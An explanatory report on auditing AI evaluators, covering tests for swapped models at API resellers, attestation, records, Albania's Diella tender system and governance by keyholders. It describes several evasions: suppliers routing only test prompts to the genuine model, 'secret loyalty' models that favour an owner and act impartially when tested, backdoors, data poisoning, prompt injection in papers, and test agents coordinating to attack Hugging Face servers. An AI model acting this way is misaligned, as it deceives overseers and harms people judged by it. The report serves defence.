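In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each of which was one model as offered by one company. Nine companies sold access to four Llama models. Meta had published the models' parameters, so the team could run trusted copies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the team told none of the companies about the research before publishing it.

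Later audits examined resellers, which pass a customer's requests to a model that someone else runs. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints at three of these resellers with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a few diagnostic prompts. Answers from 11 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, for instance, answers from the model advertised as GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

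Some of those 11 mismatches are odd. For example, one endpoint advertised as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5. That swap would save the reseller nothing, so the tool may have misidentified the model. Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on endpoints they had built with known swaps. LLMmap missed 5% of the swaps and the MMD test missed 18.67%.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used questions about obscure facts. They kept the questions that the genuine model answered the same way every time, including those it got wrong, because other models are less likely to give the same wrong answer. They then tested whether a reseller's endpoint differed from the stored answers more often than the genuine model did. Of 28 endpoints on six platforms, seven failed, though two were near the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. In the clearest case, answers from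 an endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored ones 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the genuine model.

| Endpoints tested | Test | Size of one audit | Found to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 at nine companies, summer 2024 | MMD | 200 to 250 answers from each source | 11 (35%) |
| 24 at three unofficial resellers | LLMmap | 8 diagnostic prompts | 11 (46%) |
| 28 on six reseller platforms | Obscure facts | 224 to 681 questions | 7 (25%) |

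Each team chose a different part of the market, so the percentages don't show a trend. They also don't show how often model companies swap their own models. For a closed model such as Claude, the company's own service is the reference, and outsiders have no independent copy to compare it with.

An organisation can still check whether a service stays the same over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (December 2025) did this for hundreds of endpoints by recording the probability each model assigned to different first words of its answer. It reports dozens of unexplained changes. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can alter which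 one it gives. The paper reports that this costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. A fund could collect such answers on the day it approves its evaluator and repeat the prompts every morning during marking.

### A difference is not yet a swap

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but the model may still be the right one. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the length of the prompts that auditors sent to nine endpoints with the length that the providers reported. For five of the nine, the reported length was greater, which suggests that the provider had added a hidden prompt. The MMD test rejected all five. The hidden prompts, a swapped model or both could have caused the rejections.

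This is a serious flaw in the test for someone trying to catch a dishonest reseller. It matters less to an organisation that uses an AI evaluator, because a hidden prompt also changes the deployed version, and the edits to Grok showed that a single added line can change verdicts.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences affect quality. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven services departed from a reference model and found little link with their accuracy on difficult science questions, though seven services are too few to rule out a moderate link. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's service but only about 37% through the three resellers. LLMmap had identified the right model at all three resellers, so passing an identity test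 doesn't guarantee the same performance. An organisation should also test the service on its own kind of case.

### How many questions a simple test needs

An organisation without a statistician can count how often the service agrees with a set of reference answers. Suppose the approved model agrees with them 95% of the time and a cheaper substitute 90% of the time. The auditor asks the approved model and the service *n* questions each and compares their rates of agreement.

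Two conventional choices determine *n*. A significance level of 5% means that an honest service fails the test one time in 20. A power of 80% means that a service using the substitute fails it four times in five. In the standard formula, these choices appear as 1.96 and 0.84:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The auditor needs about 430 questions in each group. Fewer are usually enough if both groups use the same questions and the auditor compares the answers one by one.

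The number rises steeply if the supplier sends only some requests to the substitute, because the difference shrinks and the formula divides by its square.

| Requests sent to the substitute | Agreement with the reference answers | Questions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 430 |
| Half | 92.5% | 1,470 |
| One in five | 94% | 8,150 |
| One in ten | 94.5% | 31,200 |

The MMD weakens in the same way. If a share π of the answers comes from the substitute, the MMD falls to π² of its full value, so swapping a fifth of the answers leaves 4% of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect with two large Llama models. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged a service that made no substitutions. On smaller models, the test rarely detected the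 compressed version even when it gave all the answers.

Newer tests need fewer requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking it to make trivial choices, such as picking a random number or colour. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It detected most complete swaps among 16 models, but changes to the settings also made some endpoints fail even though they were serving the model they claimed.

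A company called TokenRhythm Technologies published a test in October 2026 that looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. For each answer, the auditor uses a copy of the model to calculate how surprising every word is, and adds the results up:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer with *z* above 3 counts as atypical. Honest services use different settings, which tend to make all of a service's answers more surprising or all of them less so. The auditor therefore first corrects for any shift shared by the whole batch. If only a few answers are substituted, they still stand out after this correction.

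*API-TAIL* (2026) reports results for 200 requests, 10% of which went to a substitute model. The MMD test, adapted to the same conditions, detected nothing. The paper's new test caught at least 69% of the swaps in 13 of 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 honest endpoints. In one combination, it missed every swap. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, which a supplier would also be running if it had failed to update. The test needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

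### A swap on one case

All of these tests assume that the supplier treats the test questions like real cases. Suppose someone at the company that supplies the river fund's model wants the angling club to win, and sends only the club's application to a version of the model instructed to be generous. The fund's 430 test questions all go to the approved model, so the chance of an alarm is 5%, the same as for an honest supplier, and it would still be 5% if the fund asked 43,000 questions.

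A supplier could also recognise prompts from well-known tests and pass only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe. Fresh questions make this harder, which is one reason Fang and colleagues generate new ones for each model. A supplier can also select by customer or time of day, so it helps to send the test through the fund's usual account, mixed in with real applications. None of these measures would reveal that the supplier had swapped the model for one named applicant.

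To catch that, the fund has to examine the real cases. If it has stored the complete text behind each verdict, it can rerun some applications on a copy of the approved model that the supplier doesn't control. As with audits for forged data, it should start with the 20 winners, which will include the club if the swap worked. The attacker could instead have lowered the village association's mark, so the fund should also rerun the applications just below the funding line.

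The rerun won't reproduce the original answer word for word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, with settings that should have removed all randomness. No answer from a service exactly matched their copy's, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The fund should therefore run each application many times and look at the spread of marks. If the approved version gives the club between 6.4 and 6.8 in 50 runs and the recorded mark is 7.9, someone needs to explain the difference. A recorded mark of 6.8 wouldn't show whether the approved version gave it, though it could be enough to win a close contest.

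### Hashes, secure hardware and proofs of computation

Stronger methods provide evidence about the computation itself, so they can cover a single verdict.

A hash takes the least work, because anyone who holds the model file can compute one in minutes. A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file. The model's developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops an intermediary from passing off an altered file as the developer's. But neither a hash nor a signature stops the supplier from running a different file.

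Attestation lets the fund check that a running machine has loaded the approved file. The model runs inside a protected area of the chip, which even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the software and model it has loaded, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The fund compares this hash with the approved one. The protected area must also either sign each answer or handle the connection's encryption itself. Otherwise the supplier could attest one machine and answer from another.

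Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a model by running a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, as on a busy service, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin answering. With one request at a time, it produced 15% less text per second. The slowdown could be different for a large model spread over many chips.

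Attestation replaces trust in the supplier with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders must be able to inspect the software around the model, because they learn little from a hash of unknown software. The supplier also has to agree to attestation and inspection, and a supplier that swaps models to save money has a reason to refuse.

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need to trust the hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, the supplier produces a proof that the answer came from those parameters and that input. Anyone can check the proof, and a closed model can stay secret. But these proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

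*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the supplier store a small commitment for each answer and that an auditor later pick fewer than one in 100,000 for a full check. Storing the commitments reduces the service's output by less than 1%, but a full check takes hundreds of times longer than producing the answer. The researchers measured the checking time inside a protected processor, so a purely cryptographic proof would probably take even longer.

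Such sparse sampling is effective against a supplier who cheats on millions of requests to save money. It gives the river fund almost no protection, because the chance that the sample includes any of its 200 applications is about 0.2%. But the fund makes few decisions, and each is worth 40,000 euros, so it can reasonably run a full check on all 20 winners. If marking an application takes ten seconds and the check takes 500 times as long, this takes about 28 hours of computing.

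| Method | What it establishes | Measured cost | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The service answers the test questions like the approved model | From less than a cent to about a dollar an audit | The source of the reference answers, and the supplier not to single out real cases |
| Hash | Two files are identical | Minutes of computing | Whoever says that this file ran |
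| Signed model file | A named developer vouches for the file | Minutes of computing | The developer, and whoever says that this file ran |
| Attestation | The approved software and model ran on a protected chip | 3% to 15% less output on one chip | The chip's manufacturer |
| Proof of computation | The answer came from the committed parameters and the recorded input | Hundreds of times the computing of each answer checked | The mathematics, and whoever approved the parameters |

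These methods establish which model ran, but not whether the model was good or its evidence was true. They would not reveal that someone had planted a backdoor in the model before the fund approved the file, or had heated a temperature sensor to change its reading. Andrew Hall's plan for a fixed judge needs attestation or a proof of computation to show that the locked model ran.

### The record each verdict should carry

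The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute proceedings, says its AI arbitrator shows the parties a summary of how it interpreted their submissions, including the claims and issues it identified, so they can check it for mistakes. The summary helps a party find a misread document, but it doesn't identify the model used. The association also says that such a system needs fresh validation whenever the underlying model changes.

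The choice of model can change who wins a dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment with 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Given the same instructions and files, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Ten of the 11 changed verdicts went from the customer to Lemon, and Lemon's success rate rose from 86% to 95%.

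In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Opus 4.7 treated the charge as likely fraud because the company had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.8 also found the company's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The article doesn't report how often the same version gives a different verdict when rerun, so some of the 11 changes could be random, but chance alone is unlikely to explain their direction. The changes required no attack. A supplier that upgraded the model partway through a batch would have given some customers a stricter judge than others.

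The article's three authors work for or advise Kleros, which settles disputes with human jurors and so competes with AI arbitrators, but their argument for disclosure doesn't depend on that. Parties to an arbitration learn who the arbitrator is and can object, and the article says they should learn the model and its version in the same way. Otherwise, a company that knows which version favours it could write that version into its customer contracts without anyone noticing. The article also suggests lists of approved models and panels of several models. A panel would even out the leanings of single models, but less than the authors hope if the models share the same errors, as Kota's three models did on Kalshi questions.

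Disclosing the model before the decision helps applicants who want to rehearse against it. In a dispute, disclosure is still worth the risk, because a party can't object to a judge it doesn't know about. A grant fund, though, faces hundreds of applicants with time to experiment, so it could instead publish a hash of the model's name and version before the call, as it could with secret weights, and reveal them with the results. Applicants could then object to the model only on appeal.

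A record is also necessary when someone discovers a fault later. A 2026 commentary in SC Media asks whether a company that tests AI systems could say, three months after a test, whether it had used a configuration that turned out to be defective. It recommends a dated record of every run, with the versions and settings in force and a reference to the stored evidence. For an AI evaluator, the record should cover all five inputs to the verdict:

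| Input | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Evidence (*e*) | The complete text about the case, and who supplied each part |
| Evaluation weights (*w*) | The weights or criteria in force, and when the organisation adopted them |
| Model parameters (*θ*) | The exact model version, with a hash or attestation if the supplier provides one |
| Prompt (*p*) | The full prompt, including any text that other software added |
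| Oracle (*o*) | The answer accepted as true, and who gave it |

The record should also contain the date, the settings, the software version, the model's full output, and the name of anyone who confirmed or changed the verdict. If the supplier gives only a general product name, the record should say so, because the supplier may use the same name for a new version.

The fund can't publish all of this, because applications contain private information. But it can give each applicant the model version and a hash of the whole record along with the verdict, and show the record itself to an appeal panel. The panel also needs the power to order a new verdict if it finds that the wrong version ran.

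## Control of the evaluator's owner: Albania's Diella

An appeal panel has only the powers that the evaluator's owner gives it. The owner also appoints the people who set the criteria, choose the supplier and keep the records, so anyone who controls the owner can influence every input to a verdict. Albania's government has promised to let an AI system called Diella judge public tenders, while prosecutors accuse the people who led the agency behind Diella of rigging tenders. There is no sign that an AI judged any of the suspect tenders.

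### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use e-Albania, the state's online portal. Prime Minister Edi Rama later gave it a place in his new cabinet, which parliament approved on 18 September 2025. At that session the government played a recorded speech by Diella's avatar. According to a report by the news agency EFE in ABC Color, the speech claimed that Diella had no personal ambitions or interests and promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

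The new minister received no building, staff or budget. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and continued to run it. The government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

The claim to have no interests may be true of the model, which has no relatives to hire and can't use a bribe, but its owner, AKSHI, buys software and services for the state through its own tenders. If Diella evaluated those tenders, the buyer would also control the evaluator. This conflict of interest would exist even if everyone at AKSHI were honest.

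### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, announced an operation that put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. The operation targeted eight people in all, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of directing a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Both men evaded the police at the time.

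SPAK has investigated 19 tenders worth up to about 59 million euros in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners in advance, inflated contract values and directed millions of euros to companies connected to the two businessmen. AKSHI handled some of its contracts as state secrets, which would have made any rigging harder for outsiders to see.

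IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds an allegation of kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. It also reports that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development and that prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused as of mid-August.

French police had arrested Beqiraj in July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than 40 million euros, but an appeals court overturned part of the decision.

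Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports that Albania's High Court had released Karçanaj from house arrest by October, after her lawyers appealed. She must still report to the authorities twice a month and may not leave the country. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* shows that she was still reporting to them in mid-November. The accusations remain unproven.

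### What Diella does now

ABC Color reported in September 2026 that there was no sign anyone had used Diella itself to break the rules. There had been little opportunity to do so. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that Diella's tender project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described Diella as a standard electronic service with a human face and name.

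In November Rama expanded the government's plans, presenting a new system of central purchasing. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that Diella would manage a virtual file on each business, so companies would no longer have to gather documents for every bid. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. He has not explained how much either system would decide. Even if officials make every decision, whoever controls the files will control much of the evidence behind those decisions.

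### What an owner could do

Nobody has accused AKSHI or the government of manipulating Diella in any of the ways described here. Any owner of an AI evaluator that judges tenders could use them.

Suppose a ministry is buying software. Company A bids 1,000,000 euros and gets 6 out of 10 for quality, while company B bids 1,250,000 euros and gets 8. The evaluator scores price by dividing the lowest bid by each company's bid and multiplying by ten, which gives A 10 and B 8. Price has a weight of 0.6 and quality 0.4, so A wins by 8.4 to 8.0.

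An owner who prefers B can lower the weight of price to just under 0.5. Publishing the weights before the call stops the owner from changing them after the bids arrive, but an owner who already knows who will bid can choose weights that suit B from the start. The prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former leaders of something similar, favouring companies through unlawful criteria. Fixing the weights for all tenders of the same kind would make it harder to tailor the criteria to one company.

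The owner could also arrange a sham bid without changing the weights. Company C offers to do the work for 620,000 euros, with a proposal so poor that it gets 0 for quality. C can't win, but its low price reduces both A's and B's price marks, and A loses more marks than B.

| Company | Price | Quality mark | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000,000 | 6 | 8.40 | 6.12 |
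| B | €1,250,000 | 8 | 8.00 | 6.18 |
| C | €620,000 | 0 | – | 6.00 |

B now wins, although neither bid nor the weights have changed. Marking each price against a fixed amount published in advance, such as the budget, would prevent this, because a third bid would then have no effect on the other two scores. SPAK alleges sham participation in AKSHI's tenders, but press reports don't explain how the sham bidders affected the results.

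If the evaluator reads virtual files, the owner can delete a competitor's safety certificate or add a false tax debt. A company that no longer assembles its own documents may never notice the change. Each bidder should therefore receive a signed copy of its file and confirm that it is correct before the evaluator reads it.

Training examples could be corrupt before anyone attacks the evaluator. If the prosecutors are right about the 19 tenders, a model trained on AKSHI's past decisions would learn from rigged results as if they were correct. It might then rate bids higher for whatever the favoured companies' bids had in common. Removing those 19 cases would help, but any rigged tenders that investigators missed would remain in the training data.

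An agency is also often the oracle for its own suppliers. When a company bids again, the evaluation may depend on whether the company finished its last contract on time, and the agency that bought the work supplies that information. An owner who wants the company to win can certify that late work was on time.

Finally, the owner can order staff to run a different version for one tender and then classify the records. A hash or an attestation would expose the change only if someone outside the agency could examine it, and in a state-secret tender the owner may decide which outsiders may do so.

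### Attacks on appeals

A losing company that suspects any of this can appeal, so an attacker may also need to stop the appeal. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. SPAK has also accused the group of using violence and intimidation against other competitors, sometimes when an appeal could have changed who won.

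Sham bidders make this kind of attack easier. If five companies bid and all are genuine, the attacker may have to silence four losers. If three of the losers are shams, only the fourth has a reason to complain.

Rama promised in November that anyone with concerns about a tender would be able to check it by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". This would improve on a system that only its owner could inspect. But he expects the losing bidders to do the checking, and the group allegedly threatened them.

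An appeal should therefore continue after the company withdraws it, at least in some cases. Suppose an independent body examines one in five withdrawn appeals, chosen at random. Someone who forces companies to withdraw appeals against 12 tenders then has a 93% chance of facing at least one examination, because

1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%

The body could also examine every case in which a company withdraws several appeals within a few months. Companies often withdraw for innocent reasons, so a withdrawal shouldn't count as proof of intimidation.

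Random checks of tenders that nobody appealed would protect companies too frightened to complain. The auditor would have to rerun the AI's evaluation and also examine the criteria and the bidders.

### Secret loyalties

An owner who expects outsiders to inspect the evidence and the weights might try to hide the favouritism inside the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the term "secret loyalty" for a model that covertly works for an attacker's interests across many situations. Such a model looks for opportunities itself and, unlike a model with a backdoor, needs no trigger. It might favour its owner's company only in close contests and write a convincing reason each time.

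Outsiders would find this hard to detect from the results. Suppose the company would win 30% of tenders with an honest evaluator and 40% with the loyal model. Over 19 tenders, it would win an average of 5.7 with the honest evaluator and 7.6 with the loyal model. Even with the honest evaluator, it would win eight or more about 18% of the time.

A name-swap test would expose a model that simply favoured the company's name. The test might fail if the model could recognise the company from its product or earlier contracts. A capable enough model might also notice that it was being tested and behave impartially until the test was over.

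Banerjee and Aarne argue that current models lack the intelligence, awareness and independence to do all this, but may acquire them soon. That is a judgement, and the evidence is changing quickly. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The incident showed that the agents had a worrying degree of independence, but not that they were loyal to a particular person.

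A company's leaders are well placed to plant a secret loyalty because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The same is true of the head of a state agency.

Their proposed checks start with the infrastructure, meaning the computers and accounts used to build and run the model. They recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to detect disloyal staff. They also recommend that developers sign each saved copy of the model during training and verify the signature at every later stage, so that nobody can replace it with a poisoned copy.

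For the training data, they recommend filters and a record of where every item came from. But in Phantom Transfer, an experiment they cite, a language model filtering the data failed to remove poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

The model itself also needs testing. Auditors can question it and look for suspicious answers, or examine its parameters for signs of a hidden purpose. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these methods underdeveloped. Auditors who can only ask questions are at a disadvantage, as in the backdoor experiments.

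All of these checks can fail if the owner is the attacker. An owner can grant access to an accomplice, choose which training records to keep and dismiss the auditor. So someone the owner can't dismiss has to hold the logs and run the tests.

### Secret rules for testing AI models

The same question arises in the United States, where the executive branch reviews companies' advanced AI models before release. The Foundation for American Innovation sees a conflict of interest here. Federal agencies have good reason to search for a model's loyalty to a foreign state or to its developer, but little reason to search for loyalty to the administration. Developers also depend on the government for contracts and for export licences that affect their supply of chips, so they may try to please it even without orders.

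In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. Under the order, companies would give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and selected "trusted partners" could then receive early access. A separate classified process would determine which models were powerful enough to qualify.

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was ready but wouldn't say what it contained. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks the court to order the agencies to process the requests quickly.

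Protect Democracy alleges that the government shared the framework with selected AI companies while withholding it from Congress and the public. It argues that outsiders can't tell whether favouritism affects who gets access to a model, and that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." These are one party's claims in a lawsuit, and the complaint doesn't show that any official has favoured anyone. It is also unknown whether an AI judges the models under this framework.

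The government describes the framework as voluntary. The official acknowledged that it was not classified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy doubts that the companies have a choice. It points to a June directive from the Department of Commerce that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

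The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, much as an applicant could rehearse against a published prompt. But Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified tests or the thresholds. Knowing who takes part, and on what terms, would help outsiders find favouritism without helping developers train their models to pass the tests.

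The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that earlier, in May, the Department of Commerce removed a web page about its agreements to test models from the three companies. Reuters could not establish why.

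The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create a separate evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. This would reduce the president's influence over the tests but increase that of Congress, so the evaluator would also need protection from whichever party held the majority. The foundation adds that developers might welcome outside tests, because they could tell an official who demanded a hidden loyalty that auditors would find it.

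### Sharing control among keyholders

An owner can also give up the power to change the evaluator without others' approval. For example, the software could accept a new model, prompt or set of weights only if at least three of five keyholders sign it with their digital keys. An attacker would then have to control three keyholders, by bribing them, threatening them or getting allies appointed.

If each keyholder has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker captures three or more is

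10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The first term is the probability that exactly three keyholders are captured, which can happen in ten ways. The second is the probability for exactly four, and the last is for all five. A single, equally vulnerable owner would have a 10% chance of being captured, so sharing control cuts the risk by more than 90%.

This protection can vanish if one person appoints all five. Suppose that person also has a 10% chance of capture and, once captured, fills every seat with allies. Even if the appointer stays honest, an attacker can still capture the keyholders individually, which adds a little to the risk:

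0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0086 ≈ 10.8%

If one person appoints all five keyholders, they give no more protection than a single owner, and they cost more. The same is true if that person appoints only three, because three signatures are enough. If nobody appoints more than two, a captured appointer still needs help from at least one independent keyholder.

| Who appoints the keyholders | Chance that an attacker controls at least three |
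|---|---|
| Five independent bodies appoint one each | 0.9% |
| One person appoints two, and three independent bodies appoint one each | 3.5% |
| One person appoints three or more | 10.8% |

Keyholders who are appointed independently can still face the same threat. If a violent group could raise each keyholder's chance of capture to 30%, the chance of losing three or more would be 16%. The accusations in Albania already involve people from several institutions, including AKSHI and the Tirana police. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports that the investigation has also touched on Agasi's links with a former head of the intelligence service, who is under house arrest. If one network can reach all these institutions, choosing keyholders from different institutions does not make their chances of capture independent, which the calculation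 requires.

Requiring all five signatures would make a hostile change very unlikely, but it would also let a single captured keyholder block a necessary repair. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%. Requiring three of the five signatures is a reasonable compromise because an attacker would have to capture three people either to force a change or to block one. A single keyholder could still be allowed to pause the evaluator for a few days, provided that repeated pauses need more signatures.

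The keys must control the system that gives the verdicts. Otherwise the owner could leave the approved evaluator untouched and use verdicts from another one. Each verdict therefore needs an attestation, which outsiders can check, that it came from the approved evaluator. A government with a parliamentary majority could still abolish the keyholders by changing the law, but it would have to do so in public.

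### What independence costs

Appointments by separate bodies take time, and the bodies may disagree or leave seats empty. Few people in a small country understand both AI and procurement and have no connection to the bidders. Albania could ask an international organisation to appoint one keyholder. Albania's central purchasing operator has signed an agreement for six months of technical support from UNOPS, a United Nations agency, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

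Audits cost money and create new risks. The 19 suspect tenders had an average ceiling of about 3.1 million euros, so a 30,000-euro independent review of each would add about 1% to the total. The auditor would see trade secrets and perhaps state secrets, and could leak them. The Foundation for American Innovation also warns that people given access to test a model can use that access to influence it. Auditors should therefore be able to copy and examine the model, but not change the version that gives verdicts. For tenders involving state secrets, the owner should have to accept a security-cleared auditor chosen by someone else.

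Appeals delay purchases, and a losing company may appeal simply to hold up a rival. A fee discourages this, but it also discourages small companies with good cases. Refunding the fee when an appeal succeeds would remove part of their burden, and a short deadline for the decision would limit the delay. In an emergency, the buyer could sign a temporary contract while the appeal continued.

The river fund can afford most of this. Its 20 grants total 800,000 euros. Paying five keyholders 400 euros a day for two days would cost 4,000 euros, or 0.5% of that. The board, the applicants, the water authority, a university and a local court could each appoint one keyholder. The board could still choose what kind of river restoration to support, but it would need two outside signatures to change the evaluator.

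## Which attack routes matter most

Most organisations can't put every defence in place at once, so they need to know which attacks would corrupt the most verdicts. The table compares the six routes using the documented cases. An asterisk marks an entry based on judgement because no case settles it.

| Route | Access needed | Verdicts affected by one act | Time to discovery | Can the organisation undo the damage? | Can the attacker disable other defences? |
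|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A submission form (hidden instructions in papers), or a heat source beside a public road (suspected in Paris) | One paper, or every bet on one sensor | Hours in Paris; perhaps never for invented results* | A conference can reject the paper; Polymarket did not reverse the Paris payouts | No* |
| Evaluation weights | Authority over the staff (World Bank) | A whole ranking: one rushed scoring rule lowered many countries' scores | 32 months for China's altered data; perhaps as long for weights* | The Bank corrected its ranks, but not decisions that relied on them* | Partly: the Bank's reviewers worked for the managers applying pressure |
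| Training examples | Work as an annotator or supplier (BadJudge) | Every case with the trigger; one juror's 999 could shift every Deep Funding share | Perhaps never, if no test contains the trigger* | Partly: merging two models cured single scores but not comparisons | No*, though a backdoor can pass an accuracy test |
| Oracle | Enough voting tokens (UMA) | One disputed question (the minerals deal) | At once: someone challenged the false answer before the vote | Polymarket refused refunds | Partly: an appeal to the same voters is useless* |
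| Deployed version | A way round the review process (Grok) | Every verdict until someone restores the old version | About half a day for Grok's May edit; perhaps never for a swap on one case* | The version quickly*; the verdicts only if records show which version ran | Partly: whoever made the May edit bypassed review |
| Governance control | Command of the agency (alleged at AKSHI) | 19 suspect AKSHI tenders, none known to involve an AI judge; every verdict in an automated system* | Months or years* | Slowly, because new owners must review all past verdicts* | Yes*: an owner can dismiss auditors and classify records |

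How long an attack goes undiscovered varies as much within a route as between routes. The Paris spikes and the minerals dispute surfaced quickly because outsiders could see the evidence and traders stood to lose money. At the World Bank, the people who knew about the changes feared retaliation and stayed silent for more than two years. A village association that loses a river fund grant sees only its own file, so an attack on the fund would probably stay hidden longer than one on a betting market.

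### Rival rankings

Software security specialists put manipulated input first. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation, published its latest list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Prompt injection, the technique behind the hidden instructions in scientific papers, came first. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security company Invicti, a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and records of incidents for one quarter. Of the 7,714 incidents recorded, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, according to ReversingLabs, another security company.

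*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's list on incident count alone. OWASP says teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were simply rare. The vote and the incident records differed most on misinformation (false or misleading model output), which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records, and finished seventh overall. Weighting the vote and the records differently could have changed the order.

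Banerjee and Aarne prioritise poisoned training data over other ways of tampering with a model. They point out that poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, and that a few bad documents become harder to find as the training data grow. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

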